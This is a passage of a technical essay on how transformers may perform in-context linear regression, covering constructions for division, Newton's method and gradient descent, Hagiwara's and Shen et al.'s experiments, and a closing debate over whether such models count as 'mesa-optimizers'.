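A model could implement Newton's method correctly and still fail when the inputs grow. The method starts from m = αs, and α is a fixed parameter in the construction. If αs² is 0.5 on familiar inputs, the missing share starts at 0.5 and shrinks as above. If the inputs triple, s becomes nine times larger and αs² becomes 40.5. The missing share then starts at −39.5 and grows to about 1,560 after one step and 2.4 million after two. Larger outputs don't cause this problem, because whether α is suitable depends only on the inputs. A fixed α could therefore explain a failure on rescaled inputs but not one on rescaled outputs.

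### Least squares by division

The least-squares formula can also be computed directly if the model has some way to divide. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, Katsuyuki Hagiwara built a two-layer transformer that uses normalization for this. For lines with an intercept, the formula is

ŷ = ȳ + (C/V)(x − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the context inputs and outputs, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the outputs. The first layer subtracts the averages. In the second, the vector at the query holds V, −V and two very small entries proportional to C(x − x̄), with opposite signs. The standard deviation of these four entries is almost exactly V/√2, so normalization divides the small entries by V, up to a constant.

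Hagiwara then trained ten small transformers of the same design to reproduce least-squares predictions, and checked whether the normalization in the second layer was dividing by V. The correlation used to check this exceeded 0.9 in only two models. It was 0.51 in the most accurate model, which probably reached nearly the same answers in another way.

A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, excluded the query from the averages. Two of ten runs again exceeded 0.9, and this time one of them was the most accurate of the ten. Hagiwara fitted that run's output with ten candidate terms and recovered the least-squares formula almost exactly, with coefficients of 1.000, 1.000 and −1.003 instead of 1, 1 and −1. However, the model spread the answer over more of its internal values than the construction did.

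The close match in outputs is unsurprising because Hagiwara trained the models on least-squares predictions instead of the original outputs. The match doesn't rule out gradient descent, since four well-tuned gradient steps had nearly the same error (0.000061) as the model (0.000058). The evidence for division comes from the internal correlation and the model's size, since Hagiwara's own construction needs three layers for just two gradient steps.

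This way of dividing also shows how a sound procedure could fail on larger outputs. Let t be the correct value of (C/V)(x − x̄). If we follow only the second layer's division, the construction produces

t/√(1 + t²/B²)

instead of t, where B is a large constant set by the parameters. The result can never exceed B in size, much like the boundary values that Naim, Fouilhé and Asher found. With B = 1,000, the result is too small by 0.0005 when t is 10 and by 0.5 when t is 100. Making the outputs ten times larger therefore raises the squared error about a millionfold, although the model is still using the least-squares formula. Naim, Bolte and Asher removed only the final normalization from their model, so their experiment doesn't rule out a similar problem in earlier layers.

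### Doubts about language models

These results don't show that a language model learns from its prompt by gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some transformer parameters can simulate gradient descent from the claim that language models do so. The regression experiments support only the first, weaker claim, because researchers trained those models on the kind of task they tested.

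One of their objections is that the constructions look nothing like real parameters. In LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in some attention matrices to be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer zeros. This objection is weak because only certain products of the matrices matter, so we can rotate two of them together, which fills in the zeros without changing the layer's output. Their objection about prompt length is better. The construction divides by the number of examples, and they ask how a model with fixed parameters would obtain that number.

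Shen and colleagues also gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders, and its predictions varied considerably. Gradient descent on all eight examples at once gives the same predictions whatever the order. Versions of gradient descent that do depend on order still varied less than LLaMA-7B.

Finally, they fine-tuned the model on the examples from its prompt and compared this with prompting. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy at sorting news articles by topic. Fine-tuning on 512 gave 69%, about what the model achieved with only a few examples in its prompt. The words the model gave the highest probability also differed more between fine-tuning and prompting than between two orderings of the same prompt examples.

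These results are convincing evidence against the broad claim that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning. They are less informative about the regression papers' proposal that the network runs gradient descent on a small linear model hidden inside it. Shen and colleagues tested that proposal by fine-tuning one set of matrices in a single layer, but acknowledge that they couldn't search all the possible locations. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

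### Whether these models are optimizers

Von Oswald and colleagues drew the broader conclusion from their linear attention results that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers". The term comes from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), who were concerned that training might produce a model that pursues an objective of its own. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it, and a mesa-optimizer as an optimizer produced by training. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), a follow-up by von Oswald and others, extends the claim to models that predict the next item in a sequence. It proposes that training installs a gradient-based learning algorithm that nobody built in.

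In an Alignment Forum discussion of the original result, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, nostalgebraist objected that calling a system an "optimizer" is vacuous unless it can adapt to a different objective. Otherwise, we could call any program an optimizer by choosing an objective that its behavior happens to maximize. The model performs gradient descent on squared error as one fixed operation, and can't apply gradient descent to other error functions.

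Suppose three examples all have the input 1, and their outputs are 0, 0 and 3. For that input, predicting the average, 1, minimizes total squared error, while predicting the median, 0, minimizes total absolute error. A layer built for squared error will always move the prediction toward 1, and nothing in the prompt can change that target to 0.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer doesn't require an objective that can change, so a chess program that can only search for winning moves still counts. But the definition does require a search and an explicit objective, and one layer of linear attention probably has neither. The layer adds up the context outputs, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the query, and never compares candidate answers or computes a squared error. A deeper model that improves its estimate layer by layer is more likely to meet the definition, though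 it could reduce its error without representing that error.

A further objection is that fitting a line involves no goal in the outside world. The definition doesn't require one, but it was motivated by a worry about models that choose actions for their consequences. A regression model doesn't choose actions that way, and its squared error concerns only the numbers in its prompt.

If the definition depends on an internal search, the model's predictions can't show whether the model meets it. On the five sine points, a model that runs gradient descent until it converges and a model that divides 5.89 by 13.75 both predict 1.29, but only the first does anything like a search.
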